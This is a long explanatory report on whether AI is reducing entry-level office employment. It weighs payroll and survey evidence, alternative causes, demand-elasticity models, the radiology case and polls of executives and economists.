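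The most recent test of graduate unemployment found no effect from AI. Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, used the government's monthly household survey to study graduates aged 22 to 25 who had left education. They focused on June to August 2026 because unemployment in this group is usually almost two percentage points higher in summer, and because they thought 2026 might be the first year when enough firms used AI for an effect to show. They compared that summer with the previous four, and they compared recent graduates with older graduates and with young people without degrees.

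Unemployment among recent graduates did not jump in summer 2026, and it did not rise significantly relative to either comparison group. When Fairlie and Wu also counted graduates who wanted a job but were not actively looking for one, the rate was nearly two percentage points higher but still did not rise significantly in 2026.

Their result counts against the idea that large numbers of graduates were suddenly out of work. It does not contradict the finding about earnings, because anyone with a job counts as employed in the unemployment rate, whatever it pays. The household survey also includes few people of any given age in any given occupation. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues tried to repeat their analysis with it, the results were too noisy to be of much use.

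### The dispute over the cause

Almost everyone in this debate agrees that young people have had more trouble getting office jobs. They disagree about whether AI is the cause, because several other things happened to the same occupations at about the same time. Brynjolfsson and colleagues describe their findings as early indicators and do not claim to have measured AI's effect, but they tested other explanations by comparing occupations that were alike in some other respect. The table shows how far employment of 22-to-25-year-olds in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI fell behind their employment in the least exposed fifth, at firms with ADP records going back to 2018.

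| What the comparison adjusts for | Gap by June 2026 |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 17.9 points |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | 17.8 points |
| Remote work | 15.2 points |
| Share of workers with a degree | 9.1 points |
| All three | 8.0 points |

Adjusting for each occupation's sensitivity to interest rates hardly changes the gap, because the most sensitive occupations, such as construction, mostly have little exposure to AI. Companies tend to hire less when borrowing is expensive, and the Federal Reserve began raising rates in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT appeared, but the gap kept growing long after rates had peaked. In *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) similarly argued in February that interest rates affect overall employment but do not explain why beginners did so much worse.

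The economists acknowledge a weakness in this reply. They measured sensitivity using interest rate changes from before 2020, which mostly affected goods-producing industries, so the measure may miss how the 2022 increases affected software companies and other office employers. Tucker used a different method and concluded that interest rates could explain up to a quarter of the relative decline in early-career employment.

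Companies also hired too many people during the pandemic, especially in technology, and later corrected the mistake. Employment of young workers in the most exposed occupations, compared with the least exposed, rose by about 13 points from its 2018–2019 level to a peak in mid-2020. It had returned to that level by November 2022. A simple correction should have ended there, but relative employment has since fallen by about another 17 points. Leaving out technology firms or computer occupations makes little difference to the result.

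A 2022 change in US tax law could explain a shortage of junior programming jobs, but it can't explain a similar pattern in occupations that have nothing to do with computers. The change stopped companies from immediately deducting software development costs from their taxable income, which made programmers more expensive to employ.

Remote work is a more serious alternative explanation for the fall in junior hiring. In OPB's *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder* (2026), the Harvard economist David Deming points out that the fall started about six months before ChatGPT's release, and he thinks remote work is a more likely cause than AI. The New York Fed found that companies are less likely to hire recent graduates into jobs that people can do from home, and that AI did not explain the rise in young graduates' unemployment. Employers may well be reluctant to train beginners they rarely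 see.

Adjusting for remote work reduces the ADP gap only slightly. AI-exposed occupations also did worse among jobs that are hard to do from home, such as bank teller, filing clerk and receptionist. But other economists, using online professional profiles and job advertisements, found that remote work explains much of AI's apparent effect. Brynjolfsson and colleagues could not reproduce that result with payroll records and attribute the disagreement to the data. Fairlie and Wu also found some link between remote work and graduate unemployment in 2026, so it is still unclear how much remote work explains.

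Adjusting for education makes the biggest difference. Comparing occupations with similar shares of graduates halves the gap, to 9.1 points. With all three adjustments together, the remaining 8.0 points could be due to chance. Something other than AI, such as the pandemic's disruption of their education, may therefore have hurt graduates in general. But AI is most useful for the kind of work graduates do, so adjusting for education may remove part of AI's own effect. Brynjolfsson and colleagues treat the gaps with and without this adjustment, about 9 and 18 points, as the ends of a range. They also found a gap in occupations where few workers have degrees, which problems specific to graduates would not explain.

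Other evidence points to a weak market for young people in general. EPI's *Class of 2026* notes that unemployment has risen over the last three years both for young graduates and for young workers without degrees, who are much less likely to have jobs exposed to AI. Employ America's *Don't Blame AI for the Rise in Recent Graduate Unemployment* shows that recent graduates' employment advantage over other workers was already shrinking in the 2010s. The advantage fell by 0.6 percentage points between summer 2021 and the release of ChatGPT, then fell faster, by another full point in the following year.

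The St. Louis Fed's *How Shifts in Labor Supply and Demand Shape Outcomes for Young Workers* compares several explanations for the rise in unemployment among 18-to-24-year-olds, including weaker demand for labor overall, a shrinking manufacturing workforce and rising demand for AI jobs. It associates about a third of the rise with employers' growing demand for AI skills, according to Higher Ed Dive. This is closer to Huang's account than to Amodei's, since it suggests that some young people miss out on jobs because they lack the skills employers want. The paper does not measure how much work AI has taken over.

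### Whether ADP's clients are typical

The size of the gap at ADP's clients may not apply to the whole country, because those clients are larger than the average firm and their staff are more likely to work in exposed occupations. From 2022 to 2024, the gap between the most and least exposed young workers was 13 points in the ADP records but only 2 points in the Census Bureau's American Community Survey, which covers the entire population. The bureau changed how it weights the survey in 2024, but without the weights the gap is still only about 5 points.

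For office work, though, the gap is similar in both sources. It is 21 points in the survey and 23 points in the payroll records for professional services, information and finance combined. The sources differ mainly in education, health care and public administration, where the survey shows young people in exposed jobs doing better than others. Altman was talking about entry-level office jobs, so the match in office industries matters more to his claim than the differences elsewhere.

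Earlier versions of the paper by Brynjolfsson and colleagues based their headline figure on comparisons within individual firms, which remove the effects of anything that affects a whole company, such as falling sales. These comparisons still point to a decline among the youngest workers in exposed jobs, but its size now depends heavily on which firms the economists include and how they prepare the data. The new headline figure of 19 percent does not rely on these comparisons, so it does not account for a company's other problems.

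### Why heavy AI users may be growing

A study of about 22,000 firms by the card company Ramp and the workforce-data firm Revelio Labs found that the firms spending the most on AI increased their staff by about 10 percent. On its face, this supports Huang's claim that AI makes companies more productive and leads them to hire.

But growth may be the reason these firms buy AI. A software startup with 50 employees that has just raised $20 million might hire 20 people and give everyone an expensive coding agent, while a firm with falling sales freezes hiring and cancels its software subscriptions. Comparing the two would show AI spending and employment rising together, even if the agent had no effect on hiring. The startup might even have hired 30 people without it. Following each firm over time would help, but a company often starts spending on AI in the same month that its prospects improve.

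Total employment can fall even when AI makes a firm grow. If a law firm uses AI to win clients from three competitors, it may hire ten lawyers while the competitors dismiss 15. Firms that do not yet use AI may also stop hiring because they expect to need fewer people soon, which makes firms that use AI look better by comparison. Brynjolfsson and colleagues mention both problems, and poor measurement of AI use, as reasons for caution about studies of this kind.

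Total staff numbers also do not show whether companies hired beginners or experienced people, so they cannot settle whether Altman was right about beginners. A company can grow by 10 percent while hiring only experienced people. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite recent research suggesting that startups built around AI have smaller and more senior teams.

Denmark has better records than most countries for studying AI's effect on individual workers. Policy Gradients' *The Bottom Rung* reports that Humlum and Vestergaard surveyed 25,000 workers in 11 exposed occupations at 7,000 workplaces, then matched their answers to government data on each person's pay and hours. They found that using AI had no effect on either, and their estimates were precise enough to exclude all but small effects. But the study came out in 2025, before the agents that Huang regards as the turning point. It also surveyed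 people who already had jobs, while the American evidence is mainly about people employers did not hire. SIEPR, an economic policy institute at Stanford, notes that researchers in both Britain and the United States have found less hiring of young people in exposed jobs since 2022.

### What the records imply for Altman and Huang

Altman was right that the losses were small compared with the most alarming forecasts. In the ADP data, young workers' employment in exposed occupations fell by 11 percent in about three and a half years, far less than the half Amodei had warned of. The larger measure, a gap of 19 percent, would have to widen nearly twice as fast as it did over the past year to reach 50 percent by May 2030, when Amodei's forecast period ends. But the loss is serious for people looking for a first job, and it was still growing when Altman spoke.

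The gap was already 15 percent by July 2025, four months before the date Huang gives for AI becoming useful. If AI could do little productive work until late November, it cannot have been doing the work of most of the missing recruits in July. Some of the gap might still come from customer support, where AI was useful years earlier, and some from employers who hired less because they expected AI to improve. Much of the rest would then have other causes.

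Altman said job losses were smaller than he expected because people want to deal with people and because adoption has been slow. The records fit the second explanation better. Customer support consists largely of dealing with people, yet it is one of the occupations where Brynjolfsson and colleagues report falling employment of young workers. In the states where people use Claude most relative to the size of the workforce, employment of young workers in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI fell by about 19 percent, and the decline was smallest in the states that use it least. The state comparison is weak evidence, because states differ in many other ways, including how many technology companies they have. If AI does explain the pattern, more entry-level jobs will probably disappear as adoption spreads.

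## Why automating tasks may or may not cut jobs

If slow adoption has protected many entry-level office jobs so far, their future depends on what employers and customers do once AI handles much of the work. Huang, Amodei and Altman each gave a reason to expect that people would still have jobs. Each reason holds only under certain conditions, which economists have worked out fairly precisely.

### Three reasons jobs might survive

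Huang separates the purpose of a job from the tasks that serve it. *Nvidia's Jensen Huang says AI is killing tasks not jobs* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports the fullest version of his argument. He told startup founders in July that AI will take over many tasks, but the purpose of the job will remain. His usual example, as quoted by Gizmodo, is the radiologist, whose job is patient care and who reads scans as one task among several. *Nvidia CEO says that AI agents will make workers busier than ever* (Burleigh, 2026) reports that he also uses himself as an example, saying his tools have changed continuously in 34 years as a chief executive and he still has the job.

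But a job can disappear even when its purpose remains. Telephone operators connected callers, and automatic exchanges now do that without them. Huang therefore also relies on his older claim that people will not run out of things they want done. He says hospitals have a backlog of patients and companies have a "backlog of ideas", so a programmer who no longer has to type code will move on to something more ambitious.

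Amodei argued that if AI does 90 percent of a job, people will do ten times as much of the other 10 percent. Lichtenberg reports that Amodei drew on the Jevons paradox and on Amdahl's law, a rule from computer science that the slowest part of a system limits the speed of the whole. If a legal case takes a lawyer ten hours and AI does nine hours of the work instantly, the case still needs one hour of her time, so she can handle at most ten times as many cases as before. She would need enough clients to reach that limit.

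Altman's reason was that people care about dealing with other people. If he is right, some tasks will stay with humans however capable AI becomes. That would limit how much of a job AI can take over, but it does not determine how many people the remaining work will require.

### A formula for the number of jobs

The Jevons paradox is named after William Stanley Jevons, a 19th-century British economist who observed that Britain burned more coal as steam engines became more efficient. Similarly, if AI makes accounting cheaper, clients may buy so much more of it that firms need extra accountants. Whether this happens depends on the price elasticity of demand, the percentage by which sales rise when the price falls by one percent.

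A simple formula shows how much depends on it. Suppose AI takes over a share *a* of the human work in each unit of a product, and labor makes up a share *s* of the cost. If AI itself costs nothing and the producer passes on the whole saving, the price falls from 1 to 1 − *a·s*. With a constant elasticity *e*, customers then buy (1 − *a·s*)^(−*e*) times as much as before. Each unit needs only 1 − *a* times as much labor, so employment, as a multiple of its old level, is

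(1 − *a*)(1 − *a·s*)^(−*e*).

If AI does half the work at an accounting firm whose only cost is labor, the firm's fees fall by half. With a price elasticity of demand of 0.5, clients buy 1.41 times as much accounting, and the firm needs only 0.71 times as many accountants. With an elasticity of 1, clients buy twice as much and employment stays the same. With an elasticity of 1.5, they buy 2.83 times as much and the firm needs 1.41 times as many accountants.

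Most firms have costs besides labor. If labor is 60 percent of costs, automating half the work lowers fees by only 30 percent. Employment then falls to 71 percent of its old level even with a demand elasticity of 1, and it holds steady only if the elasticity is about 1.9.

| Work done by AI | Labor's share of cost | Jobs at *e* = 0.5 | Jobs at *e* = 1 | Jobs at *e* = 1.5 | Elasticity that keeps jobs steady |
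|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100% | 0.71 | 1.00 | 1.41 | 1.0 |
| 50% | 60% | 0.60 | 0.71 | 0.85 | 1.9 |
| 90% | 100% | 0.32 | 1.00 | 3.16 | 1.0 |
| 90% | 60% | 0.15 | 0.22 | 0.32 | 3.0 |

The lower half of the table shows Amodei's case, in which output has to rise tenfold to keep the same number of jobs. If labor is the only cost, the price falls by 90 percent and an elasticity of 1 is enough. If labor is 60 percent of the cost, the price falls by only 54 percent, and customers would still have to buy ten times as much.

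The assumptions about cost are generous. If AI costs half as much as the labor it replaces, the accounting firm in the first row can lower its fees by only a quarter and needs an elasticity of 2.4 to keep everyone. If the firm keeps the whole saving as profit, its sales don't rise and it cuts half its jobs. But AI may also make a service faster or better, which can attract customers even at the old price.

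If AI does all the work, *a* is 1 and the first factor is zero. Sales may still soar, but whatever the elasticity, the extra sales create no work for people. The change can be abrupt. If labor is the only cost and the elasticity is 1.5, employment reaches ten times its old level when AI does 99 percent of the work, then falls to zero when AI takes over the last 1 percent. Real markets would run out of customers long before employment grew that much, but the example shows why employment in an occupation can be growing even if AI will soon replace it.

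Measured gains have mostly been far smaller than 90 percent. Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond found a gain among support workers that corresponds to an *a* of about 0.13. If labor were the only cost, that gain would reduce employment by about 7 percent at an elasticity of 0.5 and raise it by about 7 percent at 1.5.

### Demand runs out

The elasticity of demand for a product can change greatly over time. In *Artificial Intelligence and Jobs*, Bessen (2019) roughly estimated it for three American industries, each at the start of mass production and again many decades later.

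| Product | Early elasticity | Later elasticity |
|---|---|---|
| Cotton cloth | 2.13 (1810) | 0.02 (1995) |
| Steel | 3.49 (1860) | 0.16 (1982) |
| Cars | 6.77 (1910) | 0.15 (2007) |

When cloth was expensive, many people could afford only one set of clothes. As it became cheaper, they bought a second set, and later curtains, until they had nearly all the cloth they wanted. During the 19th century, output per worker in cotton textiles rose almost thirtyfold while consumption rose a hundredfold, so the industry needed more than three times as many workers. Once demand leveled off, further productivity gains reduced employment. The US industry that weaves cotton and synthetic cloth had over 300,000 production workers in 1958 and 16,000 in 2011, though Bessen attributes some of the loss to foreign trade.

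This makes Amodei's tenfold increase harder to achieve than the formula suggests. Halving the price of legal advice might bring in many people who now go without a lawyer, but by the time the price has fallen by 90 percent, most of them may have all the advice they want. For employment to hold steady, demand would have to stay elastic, on average, over the whole fall in price.

Torsten Slok, an economist at the investment firm Apollo, has applied the Jevons paradox to call centers. Rogelberg quotes his argument that a lower cost per interaction doesn't mean fewer interactions. That is probably true, but more calls don't necessarily mean more staff. If AI halves the staff time per call and the number of calls rises by 30 percent, a center needs 35 percent fewer people.

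Nobody has good estimates of these elasticities for most office services. AllMind's *The one piece of data that could actually shed light* reports that Alex Imas, a University of Chicago economist whose arguments Amodei had cited, wants a "Manhattan Project" to collect them. Without those estimates, Huang's backlog of ideas is weak evidence about hiring. Any manager can list projects the company would like to do, but the elasticity depends on what customers will pay for.

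Even elastic demand might not help beginners. The formula does not distinguish between types of workers, but Lichtenberg points out that growing demand for legal services could benefit law partners but not first-year associates who have lost their document review work to AI.

### When the remaining tasks become more valuable

Exposure scores usually treat a job as a list of separate tasks, so a machine that does half of them would halve the need for the worker. In *O-Ring Automation*, Gans and Goldfarb (2026) argue that this overstates displacement when tasks depend on one another. They build on Michael Kremer's 1993 O-ring model, named after the faulty seal that destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. In many jobs, one badly done task similarly spoils the whole result.

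The model multiplies the qualities of the tasks instead of adding them. Suppose a consultant has four tasks and four hours, and the quality of each task equals the hours she spends on it. If she gives each task one hour, her output is 1 × 1 × 1 × 1 = 1. If AI does two of the tasks as well as she did, she can spend two hours on each of the others, and her output rises to 1 × 1 × 2 × 2 = 4. Even if the AI were only 60 percent as good, output would still rise, to 0.6 × 0.6 × 2 × 2 = 1.44. In *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*, Imas calls this the "focus effect" and explains that it can raise her pay because her remaining work now counts for more.

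Doubling the time on a task rarely doubles its quality, so the real gain is smaller than the numbers suggest. The model is also more useful for explaining the value of each worker than the number of workers, which still depends on demand.

Imas expects jobs with few tasks to be the most vulnerable. If a job consists of 20 tasks, an employer that spends $10 million to automate one of them still has to pay someone to do the other 19. If only one task is left, the same investment eliminates the whole salary. So he worries more about truck drivers, who mainly drive, than about management consultants, although consultants have higher exposure scores. A junior analyst who mostly cleans data and formats slides may be closer in vulnerability to a truck driver than to a senior consultant.

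Silicon Continent's *The task is not the job* also distinguishes jobs that are weak bundles of tasks, which an employer can cheaply separate, from jobs that are strong bundles. Booking flights was easy to separate from the rest of a travel agent's work, and US employment of travel agents is now more than 60 percent below its peak during the dot-com boom. But the agents who remain moved upmarket, and average weekly earnings at travel agencies rose from 87 percent of the private-sector average in 2000 to 99 percent in 2025.

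In 2013, Frey and Osborne estimated a 94 percent probability of automation for accountants, but the Bureau of Labor Statistics counts 1.6 million accountants and auditors and projects 5 percent growth through 2034. It expects the number of bookkeeping and accounting clerks to fall by 6 percent. Accountants apply tax law to particular clients and are responsible for the audits they sign, while clerks mostly record transactions.

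Splitting work between AI and people can also cost a company more than it saves. A manager at a Chinese customer service firm told one of the economists behind the bundle theory that separating routine questions from delicate ones would require too many handoffs. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (2026) adds that the order of the tasks matters as well as their number. If AI can do three consecutive steps, a company needs fewer handoffs than if a person has to step in after each one.

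Pay and employment can move in opposite directions. *The Last Ten Per Cent*, Gans's reply to Amodei's remark, describes work by David Autor and Neil Thompson on which tasks a machine removes. If software does an accounting clerk's routine entries, the exceptions and difficult clients remain. Fewer people can do that work, so wages may rise while employment falls. If the software does the difficult part instead, more people can do the rest, so employment may rise while wages fall. Beginners mostly do the routine part, so the first case is the worrying one for them.

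### How far a preference for people goes

Altman's argument has some experimental support. According to Silicon Continent, Imas and a colleague, Graelin Mandel, found that people pay extra for something others cannot have, but only half as much extra when a machine made it. Imas infers that as AI makes other things cheaper, people will spend more of their money on teaching, care, hospitality, crafts and live performance. Spending has shifted on that scale before. Farming employed 40 percent of American workers in 1900 and employs under 2 percent today.

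But the experiment was about scarce goods, and a customer who wants a handmade jacket may not care whether a person or AI prepared the tailor's tax return. Even if Imas is right, most of the jobs he expects to last are for nurses, therapists, teachers and chefs. A paralegal would have to retrain for one of those jobs and might earn less.

Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, doubts that the preference for humans would last if AI became much better. He imagines a system that matches the best therapists, knows the patient perfectly and is available at any hour, and asks whether people would still insist on a human. Some surely would, but the question is harder to dismiss for medical diagnosis, where insisting on a human might lead to a patient's death.

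Companies may also keep people because, as Silicon Continent argues, they need someone who can settle disputes between departments and be fired or sued when a decision goes wrong. This is a stronger reason than Altman's email trial because it doesn't depend on taste, but it mainly protects managers and professionals who sign off on decisions. The essay says Amodei is wrong about entry-level jobs but concedes that junior career ladders are being disrupted.

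### New tasks and other industries

The formula covers a single industry, and people who lose work in one may find it in another. The standard account comes from Daron Acemoglu, a Nobel laureate, and Pascual Restrepo of Yale. Acemoglu and Restrepo (2019), in *Automation and New Tasks*, distinguish three effects:

- **Displacement.** Machines take over tasks that people used to do. In the formula, this is the factor 1 − *a*.
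- **Productivity.** Cheaper production raises demand, both for the product itself and for other things that customers buy with the money they save. The formula includes only the first part.
- **New tasks.** Technology creates work in which people have an advantage over machines, as computers did for programmers. The formula leaves this out.

The second and third effects may not outweigh the first. Rogelberg cites a 2018 study by Acemoglu as evidence that they usually do. But in the 2019 paper, Acemoglu and Restrepo attribute the slower growth of US employment over the previous three decades to faster displacement, especially in manufacturing, along with fewer new tasks and slower productivity growth. Workers fare worst when a technology replaces them but makes production only slightly cheaper, because it then creates little new demand.

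### What happened to radiologists

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, one of the most influential AI researchers, said that "people should stop training radiologists now". He thought it was completely obvious that AI would outperform them within five years, according to The Star's *Your AI radiologist will not be with you soon* (2025).

The number of practicing US radiologists grew by about 12 percent from 2010 to 2022, Quiroz-Gutierrez reports. The population grew by about 8 percent in those years, so the increase in radiologists was modest, but Hinton's advice had implied a collapse. The Decoder reports that the Mayo Clinic went from about 260 radiologists in 2016 to over 400 while adopting more than 250 AI models. In *AI isn't replacing radiologists*, Mousa puts average income in 2025 at $520,000, 48 percent more than in 2015, and counts a record 1,208 training positions that year.

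Part of the explanation is that the software fell short of expectations. Most models look for one condition in one type of image, and their performance can drop by as much as 20 percentage points on scans from other hospitals. An earlier generation of software even added work, since clinics that used it to screen mammograms did 20 percent more biopsies and found no more cancer.

Law and insurance also protect radiologists' jobs. US regulators require a doctor to read the scan unless the software has passed a much stricter test, and many malpractice insurers refuse to cover a diagnosis that no doctor has checked.

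Huang's distinction between task and job is right as well. A 2012 study of three hospitals, which Mousa cites, found that radiologists spent only 36 percent of their time interpreting images. If AI did all of that, hospitals would need 56 percent more radiology work to keep the same number of radiologists (1 / 0.64 = 1.56). Imaging per 1,000 insured Americans rose by slightly more than that, 60 percent, from 2000 to 2008. Hospitals replaced film with digital images in the early 2000s, and doctors ordered more scans because reports that had taken days began to arrive much sooner. Better scanners also contributed.

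Huang goes further and cites radiology as a case of AI creating jobs, because hospitals that read scans faster can admit more patients. The evidence for this is thin. Only about 48 percent of radiologists used AI in 2024, and much of the growth in their numbers came before AI was common in hospitals. The shortage of radiologists also has a cause unrelated to AI, which is the limited number of training places.

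Hinton has since said that he meant only image analysis and was wrong about the timing but not the direction, according to AuntMinnie's *Hinton acknowledges mistake in predicting AI replacement of radiologists*. He now expects AI and radiologists to interpret most images together. Mitchell Katz, who runs New York City's public hospitals, says the hospitals could already replace "a great deal of radiologists" with AI. AuntMinnie's *Replacing radiologists doesn’t remove risk* quotes this claim and disputes it.

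Radiology thus shows that a profession won't necessarily disappear because software does well in a test. But it is a poor guide to entry-level office work, because no law requires a licensed human to do tasks like formatting spreadsheets, and few junior analysts spend most of their day on duties that AI can't do. Mousa's own counterexample is content moderation, where machines make 94 percent of the decisions at Facebook.

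### The argument from history

In a New York Times article that Rogelberg describes, Goldman Sachs chief executive David Solomon argued that the United States had created new jobs after every disruption from electrification to the internet. He said civilian employment had grown by 145 percent since 1962.

Most of that growth reflects a larger population. The number of Americans aged 16 and over rose by about 130 percent in the same period. Even so, the figure supports Solomon's main point, because a somewhat larger share of adults had jobs than in 1962, despite computers and industrial robots. The belief that a machine doing one person's work must leave one more person unemployed is an example of what economists call the lump-of-labor fallacy, the assumption that there is a fixed amount of work to share out. The Economist made the same argument in May 2026, noting that the share of working-age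 people with jobs in the OECD, a club of mostly rich countries, kept breaking records.

The pessimists' best reply is Amodei's argument that AI is a general substitute for labor and could also do the new jobs that displaced workers would normally move into. Ojha adds Amodei's point that AI improves from weak to strong performance in each field. If that continues, people might lose work because of their general level of ability, whatever their profession, and changing careers would no longer help them.

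Solomon could point out that Goldman attributes 200,000 new jobs since 2022 to data center construction, which includes work AI can't yet do, such as pouring concrete. So the new-task effect still creates jobs for some people. But it depends on people keeping an advantage in some kinds of work, and history can't show that they will keep one over a machine that learns most skills.

Even if computers could do all valuable work, they would not necessarily cause mass unemployment. Restrepo, who sits on Anthropic's Economic Advisory Council, models such an economy, in which computing power is limited at any moment. Someone whose work would take 100 units of computing power to replicate is worth hiring at any wage below the price of those units. People therefore keep working, and on average they earn more than before, but their wages stop rising with the economy. If all human work is equivalent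 to 10 units of computing power and computers supply another 90, labor contributes a tenth of the total. When computers supply 990, labor contributes a hundredth, and almost all income eventually goes to the owners of computers.

Restrepo describes the economy's eventual state but gives no date for reaching it. Farboodi, Koh and Xia (2026) find in *Data-Driven Automation* that even an economy heading for full automation gets there slowly, with the share of tasks left to people shrinking according to a power law. In the simplest such law, the share halves each time the elapsed time doubles. If people did 40 percent of tasks after ten years, they would do 20 percent after 20 years and 10 percent after 40. For people now looking for a first job, the early years matter most, and those can still be turbulent.

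Amodei also objects to the historical argument because he expects AI to change work faster than earlier technologies did. Deming, Ong and Summers (2024) note that steam power and electricity changed the labor market over decades, but they also find signs that change has recently accelerated. US employment in retail sales, for example, fell by a quarter in ten years. Bessen argues that speed by itself doesn't eliminate jobs, and that faster progress creates jobs faster as long as demand is elastic and people still do part of the work.

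That is correct if customers respond at once, but they may need years to discover new uses for a cheaper service. Suppose AI makes a group of workers ten times as productive within three years, while sales of what they produce grow by 20 percent a year. After three years, sales are 1.73 times their old level and employers need only 17 percent of the original workers. If productivity then stays level and sales keep growing at the same rate, employment returns to its original level about 13 years after the start. Jevons would eventually be right, but a graduate who began looking for work in the third year would have to wait about ten years for employment to recover.

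## What employers and economists expect

The number of jobs lost to AI will depend partly on hiring decisions that employers haven't made yet. Researchers have asked thousands of executives about their plans and asked economists what they expect. Few of these people sell AI or the chips it runs on, so their answers help show whether people with less to gain share Huang's and Altman's optimism. Chief executives seem to have expected fewer job cuts at the end of 2025 than they did at the start of the year, but economists have become more worried.

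### The fall from 46 to 20 percent

The Wall Street Journal cited a survey of chief executives to argue that the change of mood went beyond the technology industry. The share who expected AI investment to lead to large layoffs fell from about 46 percent in January 2025 to 20 percent in May 2026, according to 凤凰网科技's *美国科技巨头态度突变* (2026), a Chinese summary of the article. The figures come from EY-Parthenon, the strategy consulting arm of the accounting firm EY. In its recent surveys, a research company questioned 1,200 chief executives of large companies in 21 countries, online and anonymously.

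EY's May press release (2026) put the 20 percent beside an earlier 46 percent, but the two figures come from different survey questions. The 46 percent believed that investing in AI would reduce headcount, and that share had dropped to 24 percent by December 2025, as EY (2026) announced in January. In March and April 2026, the survey instead asked how AI would change the company's workforce strategy over the next three years. EY-Parthenon's *Can disciplined ambition unlock growth in a volatile global economy?* (2026) shows that the 20 percent chose "Reducing hiring in certain roles". The list of answers did not mention layoffs.

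Respondents could choose only two of the seven answers. A chief executive who planned to hire fewer juniors but thought retraining and redesigned jobs mattered more would not be among the 20 percent. The share planning to hire fewer juniors may therefore be well above 20 percent.

The fall from 46 to 24 percent is the better evidence because EY describes both figures in the same terms. It happened months before Altman spoke in Sydney, so these executives were not following his lead. But employers then blamed AI for far more job cuts in 2026 than in 2025, so the calmer expectations did not lead to fewer announcements of AI-related cuts.

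Executives' answers also change with the news. In September 2025, 28 percent of those EY surveyed named geopolitical conflict as a main risk to their business, and technology and talent worried them most. By spring 2026, during a conflict in the Middle East, 56 percent named geopolitics. When people can give only two answers, they may leave out an old worry to name a new one, even if the old one still worries them as much.

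By contrast, Oliver Wyman Forum's survey *The CEO Agenda 2026* (2026) reports that the share of chief executives reducing junior roles doubled from 2025 to 2026, and the share holding headcount flat rose from 31 to 45 percent.

### Plans compared with what firms did

On average, firms said AI had hardly changed their number of employees in 2025 and would hardly change it in 2026, according to *How Might AI Change the Workplace?* (Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues, 2026). The paper analyzed 748 responses that two regional Federal Reserve banks and Duke University collected from US financial executives between November 2025 and January 2026. Large companies expected AI to reduce their staff by 0.8 percent in 2026. Firms also expected the share of routine clerical workers to shrink slightly by 2028 and the share of skilled technical workers to grow.

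These executives may not have measured AI's effects very precisely. They said AI had raised output per worker by 1.8 percent in 2025, but their own figures for revenue and staff implied a much smaller gain. Baslandze and colleagues think the revenue may come later.

The New York Fed has surveyed firms in its region about AI every August since 2024, which gives a rough check on whether firms carry out their plans. The table compares what service firms expected in the New York Fed's *Are Businesses Scaling Back Hiring Due to AI?* (2025) with what they reported a year later in its *Businesses Are Using AI to Transform Work, Not Cut Jobs* (2026).

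| Because of AI, service firms using it would | Expected in August 2025 for the next six months | Reported in August 2026 for the past six months |
|---|---|---|
| Lay off workers | 13% | 4% |
| Hire fewer workers | Nearly 25% | 15% |
| Hire more workers | 10–15% | 13% |

Firms expected more layoffs and hiring cuts than they later reported, but their forecasts of extra hiring were about right. The forecasts ran to February 2026 and the reports start that month, so the periods don't match exactly. Still, the same thing had happened the year before, when about 13 percent of firms expected layoffs and 1 percent later reported any. Based on this record, an employer's forecast of AI layoffs is more likely to be too high than too low.

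The 2026 results also show that AI use was still limited. At the median service firm that used AI, 17 percent of workers used it. If use spreads within firms, the fact that past plans had little effect may no longer be a good guide to the future.

### The newest surveys of employers

In November 2026 the Conference Board, a business research group, published a survey of 775 leaders from several countries. *Only 5% of leaders expect AI to hike headcount* (Tilo, 2026) reports that 39 percent expected AI to reduce full-time employment slightly over the next two years and 32 percent expected little or no effect. Only 5 percent expected AI to increase headcount. These answers don't fit well with Huang's view that more jobs are "very likely" within five years, although the survey couldn't include companies that don't exist yet.

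Many of these leaders had no plan for the effects they expected from AI. Only 11 percent had included those effects in company-wide workforce and financial plans, and 47 percent were still discussing them or had not begun to assess them.

British finance chiefs were gloomier. The Straits Times' *AI to cut headcount at more than half of British firms* (2026) reports that 52 percent of the 66 surveyed by the accounting firm Deloitte in September, or about 34, expected AI to reduce headcount over the next year. Even if the 66 were a random sample, the margin of error would be about 12 percentage points.

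Small changes in the wording of a survey question can produce very different results. *CEOs planning job cuts* (Nordqvist, 2026) reports that nearly all of the 825 senior executives and 1,650 heads of human resources surveyed by the consulting firm Mercer expected some AI-driven layoffs at their companies within two years. A company with 10,000 employees that dismisses five translators because of AI and hires 300 people for other jobs would count as a yes in Mercer's survey, but as a growing employer in a survey about headcount.

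EY's autumn survey has the opposite bias. Human Resources Director's *AI will drive growth at lower headcount, CEOs believe* (2026) reports that four in five chief executives expected AI to affect roles, skills and the organization of work more than the size of the workforce over the next three years. A chief executive who expected AI to change every job and eliminate a tenth of them could still give that answer.

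### What economists think

*AI leaders and economists shift stance*, a summary of a column by Ben Zaranko, reports that economists polled by the Wall Street Journal largely did not expect mass unemployment, and gives a figure of two-thirds. The poll appeared on 9 June 2026 in *Economists Weigh In on the Future of Work and AI*, which Harvard lists among the publications of the economist Jason Furman. But Chandar, who was on the panel, writes in *AI and the Supply and Demand for Labor* that the newspaper asked whether AI would bring net job losses, net job growth or no change across the economy. Net job losses are a milder outcome than mass unemployment. Five economists predicted losses, eight no change and two growth, so the two-thirds are probably the ten of 15 who did not predict losses.

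The poll question had no time limit. Chandar, who also worked on the study of young workers on ADP's payrolls, was one of the five who predicted losses, but he was thinking about the next 50 years. He expects AI to make people rich enough that many will choose to work less. An economist could also answer "no change" and still expect many people to lose one job and find another. Few of these economists shared Huang's confidence in job growth, but the poll does not show how many feared mass unemployment.

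In May, a University of Chicago panel considered whether AI would substantially increase unemployment in advanced countries over the next ten years. Chicago Booth Review's *Even Economists Aren’t Sure What AI Will Do to the Job Market* (2026) reports that, after weighting answers by confidence, a quarter disagreed, fewer than 10 percent agreed, and almost two-thirds were uncertain. Most of those who did not predict a large rise therefore did not rule one out either. The panel was more worried about pay, with more than half agreeing that AI would reduce the earnings potential of many high-skilled workers. On the Clark Center's page for the poll, Richard Schmalensee of MIT warns of "a lot of underemployment", which the unemployment rate would not count.

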